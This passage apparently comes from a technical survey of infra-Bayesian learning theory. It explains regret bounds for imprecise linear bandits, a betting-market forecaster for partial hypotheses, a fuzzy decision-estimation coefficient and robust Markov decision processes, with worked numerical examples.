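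The tolerance has to be large enough that the agent is very unlikely to remove a satisfied hypothesis. The stopping rule ensures that each cycle reduces the width of the confidence set in one direction by a factor of at least 2(D + 1), which typically removes at least 13 percent of the volume. When the set becomes very thin in some direction, the proof drops that direction and repeats the argument in the remaining dimensions. Kosoy uses this to show that only about D² ln T cycles can add much to the agent's regret.

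The loss within a cycle is also limited. If the average outcome is close to one that the followed hypothesis allows, the average reward is close to that hypothesis's promise, which is at least as high as that of any satisfied hypothesis still in the set. Until the stopping rule applies, no hypothesis in the set fits the average badly, so a cycle of τ rounds loses at most an amount proportional to √τ. As in the finite case, these square roots add up to at most the square root of T times the number of cycles. The published theorem says that, with a suitable η, infra-regret on every hypothesis is at most of the order of

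(R/S) D² W^(5/6) √T + D²,

up to logarithmic factors. (R and S are two further properties of the class.) The published version adds a bound that holds with high probability as well as on average, which the thesis had left as future work.

The number of actions does not appear in the bound, because the agent only plays actions that are best for some hypothesis. The agent can therefore have infinitely many actions without needing to try them all.

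The bound is more useful for understanding growth rates than for predicting performance. In Kosoy's medical example, where the doctor adjusts doses each month, D is 10, W is 5, S is 1 and R is at most 12. Even without the constants and logarithms, the bound stays above T, the largest possible loss, for millions of months. IUCB may do much better than its bound, but the theorem doesn't show that it would help a real patient. For ordinary linear bandits, the bound grows in proportion to D², while other algorithms achieve bounds proportional to D. Appel and Kosoy later improved the bound for imprecise linear bandits in *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, but did not address computational efficiency.

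### When regret grows only logarithmically

The thesis also proves a bound that the published version omits. This bound grows with ln T instead of √T, but it requires a positive gap g between hypotheses. Suppose the environment satisfies M, but the agent follows M′, which promises at least as much, and the best action for M′ guarantees less than V(M) under M. Over all such pairs, g is the smallest possible distance between an expected outcome that M allows for this action and one that M′ allows.

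If g is positive, an agent that follows the wrong hypothesis and plays a poor action will see outcomes that differ from the hypothesis's predictions by at least g on average. The number of rounds it needs to detect a difference of this size grows only logarithmically with the horizon T. The resulting infra-regret bound is of order R²W^(5/3)D⁴ ln T/(S²g), plus a term that does not grow with T.

One sufficient condition for a gap is that the best action's worst expected reward exceeds every other action's best expected reward by at least g. In ordinary bandits, this is the gap between the best lever and the next best. Partial hypotheses often fail this condition. For example, if M's only constraint is that the left lever pays with probability at least 0.7, the right lever could pay every time.

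Kosoy applies the result to repeated zero-sum games in which the agent does not know the payoffs. The coefficient of the logarithm is then about (mn)^(17/3)/g, where m and n are the numbers of moves available to the two players. If each player has three moves, the coefficient is at least 250,000. A standard adversarial bandit algorithm has regret of about √(mT) over T rounds, so if we ignore constants, the logarithmic bound is better only after more than 10 trillion rounds.

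### What S measures

Kosoy calls S a "sine" because it measures the angle at which a hypothesis's flat surface meets the boundary of the region of possible outcomes. Each point on the surface but outside the region has a ratio, which is its distance from the region divided by its distance from the part of the surface inside the region. S is the smallest value of this ratio over all such points, actions and hypotheses. It is close to 0 when a surface meets the boundary at a shallow angle.

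Suppose the region is a disk of radius 1 and the surface is a straight line. S is 1 if the line passes through the center, 0.8 if it passes at a distance of 0.6 from the center, and about 0.14 at a distance of 0.99. If the agent's estimate of the line's position is wrong by 0.005, the ends of the segment inside the disk shift along the line by about 0.004 at a distance of 0.6 and by about 0.041 at 0.99. The worst allowed outcome is often at one of these ends, so a small error in the line's equation can cause a large error in the promised value.

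Many natural hypotheses avoid this problem. When there are finitely many outcomes, the region of possible distributions has flat sides, and the ratio for any single surface is positive. A hypothesis that fixes the probability of one event, or one conditional probability, has S = 1. A hypothesis that fixes the probabilities of k logically independent events has S of at least 1/k.

A very small S can make an equation behave like an inequality. Suppose a hypothesis requires that

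expected reward = 0.7 + 1,000 × (probability of a rare signal).

A probability can't be negative, so the expected reward must be at least 0.7. The expected reward also can't exceed 1, so the probability of the signal is at most 0.0003. In 10,000 rounds, the agent sees at most three signals on average, so in practice it learns little more than it would from the inequality alone. Here S is about 0.001.

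Kosoy's lower bound for S uses the same effect in more dimensions. The possible outcomes form a cone, and each hypothesis is a plane that meets the cone's base at a very small angle. The height above the base is like the probability of the signal, positive but too small for the agent to measure. As the angle shrinks to zero, each hypothesis becomes an inequality, which requires only that the expected outcome lie on one side of a boundary in the base. If actions are directions in n dimensions, with n at least 4, and the angle is about 1/T, every policy has infra-regret of at least the order of T^((n−3)/(n−1)) on some hypothesis. The exponent is 0.8 for n = 11 and 0.98 for n = 101.

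With inequalities, no regret bound with a fixed power of T below 1 can hold in every dimension, even though a short list of numbers describes each hypothesis. In any fixed dimension n, average regret can still tend to zero, because the agent can restrict itself to a finite grid of actions, but the grid has to grow very quickly with n. Kosoy originally assumed equations only because they made an upper bound easier to prove, and this result shows that the assumption is hard to drop.

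### What R measures

R measures how unevenly the actions reveal the differences between hypotheses. Formally, it is the largest length of a hypothesis vector, where the length depends on how strongly the vector can affect the equations. When there is one equation and an action applies an invertible transformation to the hypothesis vector, R is related to the transformation's condition number, which is the ratio of the most to the least it stretches any vector.

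Kosoy's lower bound for R uses a problem in which hypotheses and actions are directions in the plane and the possible outcomes form a disk. For each action, a hypothesis allows the expected outcomes on a line through the center. For almost every action, this line is nearly the same whichever hypothesis holds, so the agent learns very little. The line turns to a much better position only when the action is almost exactly perpendicular to the hypothesis. Such an action guarantees more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, while nearly all others guarantee close to 0. As R grows, the range of good actions narrows. If R is about T^(3/2), the agent is unlikely to find this range within T rounds, and infra-regret grows in proportion to T. The problem has only two dimensions and S = 1, so neither D nor S explains the difficulty.

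R is small in many ordinary cases. It is at most 2 when each action has one exact expected outcome that depends linearly on the hypothesis. If, as in the medical example, an outcome is a sequence of n parts and hypotheses constrain the probability of each part given the earlier ones, R is at most 2n times the largest R for any one part.

The table compares Kosoy's upper bound with the slowest growth that any upper bound using these parameters could have. The entries for D, S and R assume that the bound is a coefficient times √T.

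| Parameter | Growth in Kosoy's bound | Slowest possible growth |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon, T | √T | √T |
| Dimension of the hypothesis space, D | D² | D |
| Angle parameter, S | 1/S | Nearly √(1/S) |
| Unevenness across actions, R | R | R^(1/3) |
| Number of equations, W | W^(5/6) | Unknown |

The entries for T and D follow from known lower bounds for ordinary linear bandits. The upper and lower bounds match only in their growth with T, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a better algorithm or proof could still considerably improve the dependence on the other parameters.

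### Finding the best promise quickly

These bounds are stated in rounds, not computing time. In each cycle, IUCB must find the most promising hypothesis in a confidence set that may have a complicated shape, and neither version of Kosoy's work shows how to do this efficiently. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for a special case in which the set of actions and the set of outcomes are each a ball, the reward is linear, and linear equations relate the action to the expected outcome. S must also stay above a known positive value.

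The simplest algorithm starts with a small set of combinations of actions and outcomes that it treats as possible. Because the set initially contains too few outcomes, its worst case looks better than it really is, which makes the agent optimistic. If some action has no possible outcome in the set, the agent plays that action to learn about it. Otherwise, it plays the action with the best worst case. It repeats the chosen action for a block of n rounds, then enlarges the set if the average outcome lies outside it. The agent never has to learn about allowed outcomes that the environment doesn't produce.

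The number of enlargements grows logarithmically with the block length n, and each adds at most n to the regret. Random noise in the averages adds about 1/√n per round. Ignoring constants and logarithms, total regret over T rounds is therefore about n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is about T^(2/3). For T = 1,000,000, the blocks are about 10,000 rounds long and regret is on the order of 10,000.

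This analysis assumes that the agent can find the best action exactly. Kosoy and Pathak's main theorem removes that assumption and improves the growth rate to √T, up to logarithmic factors, with computing time polynomial in T and the size of the problem description. They also prove that several small generalizations of the special case are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for them unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

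## Learning by betting, and which classes can be learned

The algorithms in the previous section need special structure, such as a short list of hypotheses or linear equations. Appel and Kosoy developed a method that needs much less structure. It combines a forecaster, which predicts the outcome of each action, with a rule for choosing actions based on the forecasts.

### Testing a hypothesis without a likelihood

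Bayes' rule scores a hypothesis by the probability it gave to the observations so far. A partial hypothesis gives a range of probabilities. Suppose a hypothesis M requires bits to come in matching pairs but leaves the first bit of each pair open. One process that satisfies M gives the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1 probability 1, and another gives it probability 0. Scoring hypotheses by their highest probability fails, because the hypothesis that allows everything would always score 1 and no other hypothesis could score higher. Scoring them by their lowest probability fails too, because M would score 0 whatever happened.

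A bet can test M without a likelihood. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 that the next pair of bits will match, and sells tickets for 0.5 that pay 1 if it does. A gambler who relies on M buys one ticket for each pair. If the environment satisfies M, the gambler gains 0.5 on every ticket without having to bet on the first bit of a pair. The forecaster can stop these losses only by raising the probability of a match toward 1, which amounts to learning M.

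### Forecasts that no gambler can beat

In 2017, Kosoy proved that a single forecaster can avoid being beaten by any of a countably infinite set of such gamblers. After each observation, the forecaster announces a probability distribution over the entire future. A bet pays some quantity minus its expected value under the forecast, so every bet is fair by the forecaster's probabilities. The gamblers can adjust their bets to the forecast, as long as the bets change continuously with it.

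The main lemma is that for any betting rule of this kind, there is a forecast at which the bet cannot win, whatever happens next. Suppose two gamblers bet on whether the next bit will be 1, and the forecaster gives this a probability of p. Gambler A believes the chance is at least 0.7, and buys 0.7 − p tickets if p is below 0.7. Gambler B believes the chance is at most 0.4, and sells p − 0.4 tickets if p is above 0.4. At p = 0.55, A buys 0.15 tickets and B sells 0.15, so the forecaster breaks even whether or not the bit is 1.

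If the true chance is always at least 0.7, A gains at least 0.0225 per round on average, and B pays for it. Once B's limited budget is gone, only A bets, and the forecaster has to announce at least 0.7. In the general proof, a fixed-point theorem supplies the forecast, and Kosoy combines all the gamblers into one, with weights and budgets that limit their total losses. The combined gambler never profits, so each gambler's winnings are bounded.

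Each hypothesis M needs a gambler who profits whenever the forecast stays away from M. Because M is a convex set of distributions, for any forecast outside it, some quantity has a higher expected value under every distribution in M than under the forecast. The gambler bets on that quantity. Bets about the distant future can take a long time to settle, so the gambler makes a new bet only when the earlier ones are nearly settled. If the forecast kept returning to some fixed distance from M, this gambler would win an unlimited amount with probability 1. Since no gambler can do that, the forecast converges to M.

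The theorem covers every satisfied hypothesis in the countable set, even if the environment reacts to the forecasts. If one satisfied hypothesis requires bit x to be 1 and another requires bit y to be 1, the forecaster becomes nearly certain that the two bits match, even if no single hypothesis requires this. The hypotheses can also be quite weak. Kosoy's example requires only that each of a sensor's three possible readings have a probability of at least 0.1. Any process in which the sensor shows a uniformly random reading 30 percent of the time satisfies this hypothesis, however complicated the process is.

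This convergence is weaker than the merging of opinions that Blackwell and Dubins proved for Bayesian observers. Kosoy measures the distance between forecasts in a way that discounts the distant future, for example by halving the weight with each further step. In the example of matching pairs, the forecaster becomes nearly certain that the next pair will match, and that the pair a hundred places ahead will too, but it need not become certain that every future pair will match. It might always give the mth pair an independent chance of 1/m of failing to match. These chances shrink to zero, but their sum is infinite, so the forecast gives probability 0 to every future pair matching. By choosing the discount, the designer sets how far ahead the forecasts should be reliable. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

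### Logical induction

Kosoy adapted this method from *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, which concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, such as a claim about a remote digit of π. The paper treats these probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true, so a price of 0.75 represents a probability of 75 percent. A market is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit it, which means making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), states that a computable market of this kind always exists.

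Kosoy's gamblers correspond to these traders, but they bet on a sequence of possibly random observations instead of on mathematical statements. Each gambler in her convergence proof also bets in favor of a particular hypothesis, while logical induction covers every efficient strategy. Defensive forecasting, a related method due to Shafer, Vovk and Takemura, gives only the probability of the next bit.

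Appel and Kosoy say all three lines of work inspired their forecaster, the Robust Universal Estimator (RUE). RUE predicts only the next observation for each available action, but it has explicit error bounds at every horizon, and a computer can run it if H and the set of observations are finite.

### The market inside the estimator

RUE needs a measure of how far a forecast is from a hypothesis. The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions is

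d²(P, Q) = 1 − Σ √(P(o)Q(o)), summed over observations o.

It is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if no observation is possible under both. The distance from a forecast P to a credal set K is the distance to the nearest member of K:

d²(P → K) = min over Q in K of d²(P, Q).

Appel and Kosoy also define the distance from one credal set to another as the largest distance from any member of the first set to the second set. This distance can depend on which set comes first. The distance from a forecast of 0.9 to the set "at least 0.7" is 0, because the set contains 0.9, but the distance from the set to the forecast is positive, because the set also contains 0.7.

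The market has one bettor for each hypothesis in H, a pessimist who always bets on low rewards, and a bettor with negligible wealth who keeps the forecast from giving any observation a probability of zero. Total wealth is 1. The pessimist starts with about half, and each hypothesis's bettor starts with 1/(2|H|).

Write w for a bettor's current wealth. For each action a, the market forecasts the distribution P that minimizes

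2 Σ w(M) d²(P → M(a)) + w(pessimist) × s × E_P[r(a, o)],

where the sum runs over H and the stake s is √(ln 2/T), about 0.008 for T = 10,000. The first term pulls the forecast toward the hypotheses whose bettors have the most wealth, and the second pulls it slightly toward low rewards. When the agent has acted and seen o, the market multiplies the wealth of M's bettor by

√(Q(o)/P(o)) + d²(P → M(a)),

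where Q is the member of M(a) nearest to P. The pessimist's factor is 1 + s(E_P[r(a, o)] − r(a, o)), which is above 1 if the reward is lower than the forecast led one to expect.

For example, suppose one hypothesis requires the chance of a 1 to be at least 0.8 and another requires it to be at most 0.2. If we ignore the other bettors and give the bettors for these two hypotheses equal wealth, the forecast is 0.5. If a 1 then appears, the first bettor's wealth is multiplied by 1.316 and the second's by 0.684. These factors average 1, so total wealth stays the same, and the next forecast is about 0.60. Bayes' rule, applied to complete hypotheses that set the chance at exactly 0.8 and exactly 0.2, would have used the more extreme factors 1.6 and 0.4.

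The bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever is observed and however that wealth is currently divided among them. The forecast minimizes a smooth function, so moving it slightly toward certainty in any one observation leaves that function unchanged to first order. Appel and Kosoy write out this condition for an observation o and find that the wealth-weighted average of the factors for o is 1.

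If the forecast P is in M, then Q equals P, the factor is 1, and the wealth of M's bettor doesn't change. In the two-bit example, M requires y to be 1 with probability 0.9 and leaves x open. Q, the member of M nearest to the forecast, has the same probabilities for x given y as the forecast does, so the ratio Q(o)/P(o) depends only on y. M's bettor therefore avoids the losses over x that ruined hypothesis 1 under Bayes' rule.

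If the forecast for y = 1 stayed at 0.45, where the Bayesian agent ended up, M's bettor would multiply its wealth by 1.54 whenever y was 1 and by 0.56 whenever y was 0. Since y is 1 nine times out of ten, the bettor's wealth would typically grow by about 39 percent per round. In a market with 1,000 hypotheses, this bettor starts with 1/2,000 of the total wealth and would own all of it after about 23 rounds. The forecast must therefore move closer to 0.9 before then.

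The proof uses convexity to show that the bet works against every distribution that M allows. The true distribution may differ from Q, but both belong to M(a), so every mixture of them does too. Since Q is the point in M(a) nearest to the forecast, moving from Q toward the true distribution cannot reduce the distance to the forecast. From this, Appel and Kosoy show that the expected value of 1 divided by the bettor's factor is at most 1 − d²(P → M(a)). The bettor's wealth therefore tends to grow whenever the forecast lies outside M(a), even if the environment picks a different member of M(a) each time.

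### Inaccuracy and optimism

An agent that relies on these forecasts can suffer from two kinds of error. The *inaccuracy* on M is the expected squared distance from the forecast to M(a), summed over all rounds. The *optimism* is the total amount by which the forecast reward exceeds the reward the environment gives on average. Both weight actions by the agent's own probabilities of taking them next, so the forecasts may stay wrong about actions the agent never takes.

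For complete hypotheses, low inaccuracy implies low optimism, because an accurate forecast is close to the truth. With partial hypotheses, a forecast can have zero inaccuracy and still be too optimistic. In Appel and Kosoy's example, a lever must pay at least 0.7 and actually pays 0.8, while the forecaster keeps predicting 0.9. The forecast has zero inaccuracy because it lies inside the credal set, but it is 0.1 too high.

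This can hurt the agent when there is a second lever. Suppose M requires the left lever to pay with probability at least 0.7 and the right lever with probability exactly 0.8, so V(M) is 0.8. The left lever's true probability is 0.72, but the forecaster keeps predicting 0.9. An agent that trusts the forecast pulls the left lever forever and loses 0.08 per round relative to V(M), although the forecasts never contradict M.

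The pessimistic bettor prevents this. The forecast reward is too high by 0.18 on average, so at T = 10,000 the pessimist gains about 0.15 percent of its wealth per round. At that rate its wealth would double within 500 rounds and it would own the whole market, so the forecast has to come down before then. M's bettor does not bet against the lower forecast, because M allows any forecast down to 0.7.

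Appel and Kosoy prove that, for any satisfied hypothesis M, any policy and any δ between 0 and 1, each of the following bounds holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

inaccuracy ≤ ln(2|H|/δ),

optimism ≤ √T × (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))).

The second bound is for T of at least 3 and neglects the tiny share of wealth that the extra bettor holds. The first bound follows because M's bettor can multiply its starting wealth by at most 2|H|, so the logarithm of its wealth can rise by at most ln(2|H|). The additional ln(1/δ) allows for luck.

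With 1,000 hypotheses, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the inaccuracy is at most about 12.2 and the optimism at most about 470. In the two-bit example, a forecast of 0.45 for y adds 0.129 to the inaccuracy each round, so the forecaster can be that far off in at most 94 rounds. A forecast of 0.8 adds only 0.010 and could occur in about 1,200 rounds. The inaccuracy bound does not grow with the horizon, and for a million hypotheses it is about 19.1. The optimism bound averages 0.047 per round here, and this average shrinks as the horizon grows.

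RUE forecasts a single distribution for each action. Bob's forecast was also a single distribution, and Omega made sure that he lost. Omega can still make any particular forecast by RUE wrong, but it cannot keep the agent overestimating the value of betting. For example, we can rescale the payoffs so that losing $1 gives a reward of 0 and winning $1.10 gives a reward of 1. Bob then expects 0.5 from betting and receives 0.25, while refusing would give him 0.476. A market with Bob's forecast would overestimate the reward by 0.25 per bet. If its forecasts were right in the rounds without a bet, the bound of 470 would limit it to 1,880 such bets in 10,000 rounds.

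For an infinite class, Appel and Kosoy choose a finite set of hypotheses so that every member of H is within a small distance κ of one of them. They enlarge each chosen hypothesis a little, so that whenever a member of H is satisfied, at least one enlarged hypothesis is too, and run RUE on the enlarged hypotheses. With N hypotheses, the inaccuracy is at most 2 ln(2N/δ) + 8Tκ². For example, if 10²⁰ hypotheses cover the class at a distance of κ = 0.01, the bound for T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01 is about 111.

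### From forecasts to actions

The agent needs more than the forecasts to choose an action, because an action with a poor forecast may be worth taking to learn which hypotheses hold. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) introduced the decision-estimation coefficient, a number that measures how well an agent can balance reward against information when its hypotheses are complete.

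Each way of randomizing over actions produces observations that could hardly distinguish some hypotheses from the current forecast. The randomization's worst-case loss is the most the agent would lose under any of those hypotheses, compared with the best action. The coefficient is the smallest worst-case loss that any randomization achieves. If it is small, the agent can always act so that it either loses little or gets evidence against the hypotheses under which it would lose a lot. Foster and colleagues proved that the coefficient limits how low any algorithm's regret can be. They also showed how to turn any method of estimation into a method of acting, which they named Estimation-to-Decisions, or E2D. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes it as a procedure in which the agent estimates, solves for the best randomization and then samples an action from it.

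Appel and Kosoy's version for partial hypotheses is the "fuzzy" coefficient. Let F be the forecast, with F(a) the distribution it gives for action a, and let f(a) be the expected reward of a under F(a). The coefficient at F is

min over p of max over w of Σ w(M) × (V(M) − E[f(a)]),

subject to Σ w(M) × E[d²(F(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε².

Here p is a probability distribution over actions, E averages over actions drawn from p, and the weights w(M) are nonnegative and sum to at most 1. The parameter ε determines how close to the forecast a hypothesis must be to count fully.

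This differs from the classical coefficient in three ways. The distance is one-sided, so a hypothesis counts as close if it allows the forecast. The expected reward comes from the forecast, because M gives only a worst case and the environment may do better. The cutoff at ε is gradual, so a hypothesis whose squared distance is 2ε² can still have a weight of 1/2, and half of the loss under it then counts. Appel and Kosoy needed the gradual cutoff because they could not show any regret bound for hypotheses beyond a sharp one.

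A small example shows how the coefficient leads to exploration. The agent knows that the left lever pays with probability 0.55. Under one hypothesis, the right lever pays with probability at least 0.6, and under the other, at most 0.4. The agent's current forecast for the right lever is 0.5. If it always pulls the left lever, it learns nothing, and under the first hypothesis it loses 0.05 per round. If it pulls the right lever, the forecast loss under that hypothesis is 0.1, but the squared distance between the observations and what the hypothesis allows is about 0.005. This limits the hypothesis's weight to at most ε²/0.005, which reduces how much that loss counts.

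The better choice depends on ε, and E2D sets ε² equal to the inaccuracy bound divided by T. With two hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the inaccuracy bound is about 6. At T = 1,000, the minimum is 0.05, and the agent pulls the left lever. At T = 10,000, pulling the right lever lowers the value to about 0.012, so the agent explores. The agent switches levers at a horizon of roughly 2,400 rounds. How much it explores follows from how much time it has left to use what it learns, so nobody has to specify the amount.

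### The E2D algorithm and its regret

Write β for the bound on inaccuracy and α for the bound on optimism. In each round, E2D does the following:

1. The estimator provides a forecast for every action.
2. The agent finds the distribution p that attains the fuzzy coefficient among the hypotheses it has not yet rejected, with ε = √(β/T).
3. It draws an action from p and observes the outcome.
4. It rejects any hypothesis on which the forecasts' total inaccuracy so far exceeds β.

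The last step rejects the hypothesis when the forecasts have disagreed with it this much, because they are unlikely to be that inaccurate if the hypothesis is satisfied.

Let dec_ε(H) be the largest fuzzy coefficient over all possible forecasts. Appel and Kosoy prove that for every M in H,

infra-regret of E2D ≤ 2T × dec_ε(H) + α + 2Tδ.

The last term accounts for the chance that one of the estimator's two bounds fails, since each fails with probability at most δ and a failure adds at most T to the loss. When both bounds hold, the agent's loss in a round has two parts. The first is V(M) minus the forecast reward, and the second is the forecast reward minus the actual expected reward. Summed over all rounds, the second part equals the optimism, which is at most α.

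If M is within distance ε of the forecast in some round, M can have a weight of 1, so the first part is at most dec_ε(H). If the squared distance is kε² for some k above 1, M can have a weight of 1/k, so the first part is at most k × dec_ε(H). A large loss is therefore possible only when the forecast is inaccurate, and the total inaccuracy is limited. Over all rounds, the first parts add up to at most (T + β/ε²) × dec_ε(H), which equals 2T × dec_ε(H) because ε² = β/T.

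The designer can choose δ. With 1,000 hypotheses and T = 10,000, the last two terms of the bound total 670 for δ = 0.01 and 598 for δ = 0.0001. The algorithm needs to know the horizon in advance, but Appel and Kosoy note that a standard technique removes this requirement by doubling the horizon and restarting the algorithm each time the horizon runs out.

### Which classes are learnable

How quickly regret grows depends mainly on how quickly the coefficient shrinks as ε shrinks. If β stays roughly constant, ε is proportional to 1/√T. A coefficient proportional to ε^p then contributes regret of order T × T^(−p/2) = T^(1−p/2).

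The table gives three cases, ignoring constants, logarithms and the cost of estimation.

| Coefficient shrinks as | Upper bound on infra-regret | Upper bound per round at T = 1,000,000 | Lower bound for any policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | 0.001 | None from this theorem |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | 0.03 | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | 0.1 | T^(3/4) |

A coefficient that shrinks faster than ε doesn't improve this guarantee, because the optimism bound already grows as √T. So on some easy classes, E2D's bound is worse than the bound for simple elimination, which loses at most |H| − 1 at every horizon when nothing is random.

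The lower bound applies when the coefficient shrinks more slowly than ε raised to some power below 1. In the proof, each hypothesis M has an environment that always uses the distribution in M(a) nearest to one fixed forecast. If the hypotheses are close enough to that forecast, the agent cannot reliably tell from T rounds of observations which of these environments it faces. It then behaves much the same in all of them, and in at least one it earns much less than promised.

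The two bounds leave a gap. For a coefficient proportional to ε^(1/2), the best achievable regret could lie anywhere between T^(1/2) and T^(3/4), which differ by a factor of about 32 at T = 1,000,000. For ε^(1/3), the bounds differ by a factor of about 3 at the same T. The corresponding bounds for complete hypotheses nearly match.

Even with this gap, the bounds give a test of learnability in Appel and Kosoy's sense, which requires a uniform bound that grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. A class is learnable if its coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and some estimator's inaccuracy and optimism also grow no faster than T raised to some power below 1. It is not learnable if its coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε.

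The earlier class, in which hypothesis Mₙ requires action n always to give a reward of 1, fails this test if there are infinitely many actions. However the agent randomizes, it almost never tries some of them. If the forecast is that every action gives 0, the hypotheses about those rarely tried actions are almost indistinguishable from it, so the coefficient is 1 for every ε. With only 100 actions, the agent can try them all equally often, and the coefficient at this forecast is 100ε² once ε is below 0.1.

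The condition on estimation matters only for infinite classes, since RUE meets it for every finite class with finitely many observations. RUE can also meet it for quite large infinite classes. If the logarithm of the number of hypotheses needed to cover H at distance κ grows no faster than some power of 1/κ, we can choose κ so that the inaccuracy grows no faster than T raised to some power less than 1.

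In principle, a class could fall outside the test because its coefficient follows a power of ε at some scales but stays far above it at others, so that neither condition applies. A class that fails the test may still be learnable, but slowly. If the coefficient were 1/ln(1/ε) and β stayed constant, average infra-regret under E2D would still tend to zero, but the bound on it would be about 0.29 per round even after a million rounds.

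### Better bounds for linear bandits, at a computational price

The general theory also improves the result for imprecise linear bandits. In the notation of the previous section, with a D-dimensional space of hypotheses, W equations per action and the parameters R and S, Kosoy's bound for IUCB grows as D². Appel and Kosoy show that the fuzzy coefficient is at most

16 (1/S + 1) R √(WD) × ε ln(1/ε)

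for small ε. The inaccuracy of their estimator for this class is of order D ln T, so ε is about √(D/T), up to logarithms. Multiplying the coefficient by T gives infra-regret of order

(1/S + 1) R D √(WT),

again up to logarithms. The dependence on the dimension falls from D² to D, which matches the lower bound for ordinary linear bandits. As with IUCB, the number of actions does not appear.

In Kosoy's medical example, if we ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound falls below T after about 290,000 months, while the old one, in the form that Appel and Kosoy quote, needed about 29 million. This is a large improvement, but 290,000 months is still 24,000 years. (The same method also improves a known bound for problems with several steps per episode.)

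The new bound does not come with a practical algorithm. RUE needs one bettor for each hypothesis in the finite cover. For the medical example, Appel and Kosoy's bound on the size of the cover at κ = 0.01 is about 10⁷⁰. The number of observations needed depends only on the logarithm of this figure, so for T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01 the inaccuracy bound is a manageable 340. But no computer could track 10⁷⁰ bettors. E2D must also solve a minimax problem over actions and hypotheses in every round.

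Kosoy and Pathak's efficient 2026 algorithm for a special linear case avoids both steps. It scores each action by the lowest value, over all possible outcomes, of the reward plus a penalty for outcomes unlike those it has learned to expect. The agent plays the action with the highest score until the penalty for the average outcome so far, multiplied by the number of rounds, reaches 1. This gradual penalty resembles the gradual cutoff in the fuzzy coefficient. It gives regret of order √T, compared with T^(2/3) for their simpler algorithm, which has a sharp cutoff.

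Kosoy and Pathak's special case requires the outcomes to form a ball. If the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent) while the actions still form a ball, the problem becomes NP-hard. This is discouraging for Appel and Kosoy's linear bandits, because the probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes form a simplex. The difficulty is in planning, since finding the best action is hard even for an agent that knows which hypothesis holds. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a class in which planning is easy but learning is still computationally hard. They leave open whether their techniques can give efficient learners for Appel and Kosoy's general setting.

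## States, episodes and irreversible mistakes

In the settings described so far, a hypothesis gives each action the same credal set in every round, so under the hypothesis the agent's current action doesn't limit what it can earn later. In most tasks, an action can affect later rewards. A robot that drives into a dead end has to drive out before it can do anything useful, and one that falls down the stairs may never work again.

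### Robust Markov decision processes

The standard model of such tasks is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in one of finitely many states, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A robust Markov decision process replaces these probabilities with credal sets. For each step h, state s and action a, a hypothesis M gives a credal set M(h, s, a) of distributions over the reward and the next state. As before, the environment can use any distribution in the set, and a different one each time.

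To find the promised value of M, one works backward from the last step. Let v_h(s) be the highest expected reward that an agent knowing M can secure from step h onward, starting in state s. Then

v_h(s) = max over a of min over P in M(h, s, a) of E_P[r + v_{h+1}(s′)],

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and v is 0 after the last step. V(M) is the value at the start.

For example, suppose a delivery robot's day has two steps. In the first, it takes either the main road or the side road from the depot and reaches the customer early or late. In the second, it makes the delivery, which earns an expected reward of at least 0.9 if the robot is early and at least 0.4 if it is late. The robot arrives early with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9 on the main road, and exactly 0.6 on the side road. In the worst case, the main road gives an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65, and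 the side road gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. The best policy therefore takes the side road, and the promised value is 0.70.

### An episode as a single round

The theory for separate rounds still applies if the task restarts regularly, as the robot's day does, because Appel and Kosoy allow a round to be a whole episode. The agent's choice in each round is then a policy, which gives a probability for each action at each step and state. A hypothesis M assigns to each policy the set of distributions over episodes that the policy could produce in environments satisfying M. T is now the number of episodes, and V(M) is the reward that M guarantees per episode. The agent starts every episode in the same state, but the environment's behavior may depend on earlier episodes.

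In bounds for episodic problems, H usually stands for the number of steps in an episode, S for the number of states and A for the number of actions. (Here H is not the class of hypotheses, and S is not the angle parameter from linear bandits.) With H = 5, S = 10 and A = 4, there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, policies that don't randomize. The agent can't try them all, so it has to use the fact that different policies pass through the same states.

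### Why not compete with the best policy in hindsight?

*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studied a closely related problem. In a Markov game, an opponent also makes a move at each step, and both moves determine the reward and the next state. The agent sees its rewards and the states but not the opponent's moves. A robust Markov decision process has the same structure, with the opponent choosing distributions from the credal sets.

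An ambitious goal is low regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight. Tian and colleagues proved that this can take a number of episodes exponential in H, even with two states and two actions per step. In their example, the opponent has a secret code of H bits that determines the right action in each state, and it draws a new random path through the states for every episode. The agent stays on the path as long as its actions are right, and it gets the high reward only if it is still on the path at the end. Because the path is random, the agent can't tell from the states whether it is still on it. It therefore learns nothing until the final reward, and it has to search the 2^H possible codes one at a time.

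Regret is then at least of order √(2^H T) or T, whichever is smaller. With 30 steps there are about a billion codes, so regret grows in proportion to T until there have been roughly a billion episodes.

A second example shows that the hindsight benchmark can also reward luck. In a game from *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022), the opponent plays H random bits per episode, and the agent earns 1 if it guesses the last bit correctly. Because the bits are random, there is nothing to learn, and no agent can be right more than half the time on average. But if H is large, the first H − 1 bits are different in nearly every episode, so a policy chosen afterward can use them to identify the episode and give the right last bit at least three quarters of the time. Regret over T episodes is therefore at least T/4 unless T reaches 2^(H−2).

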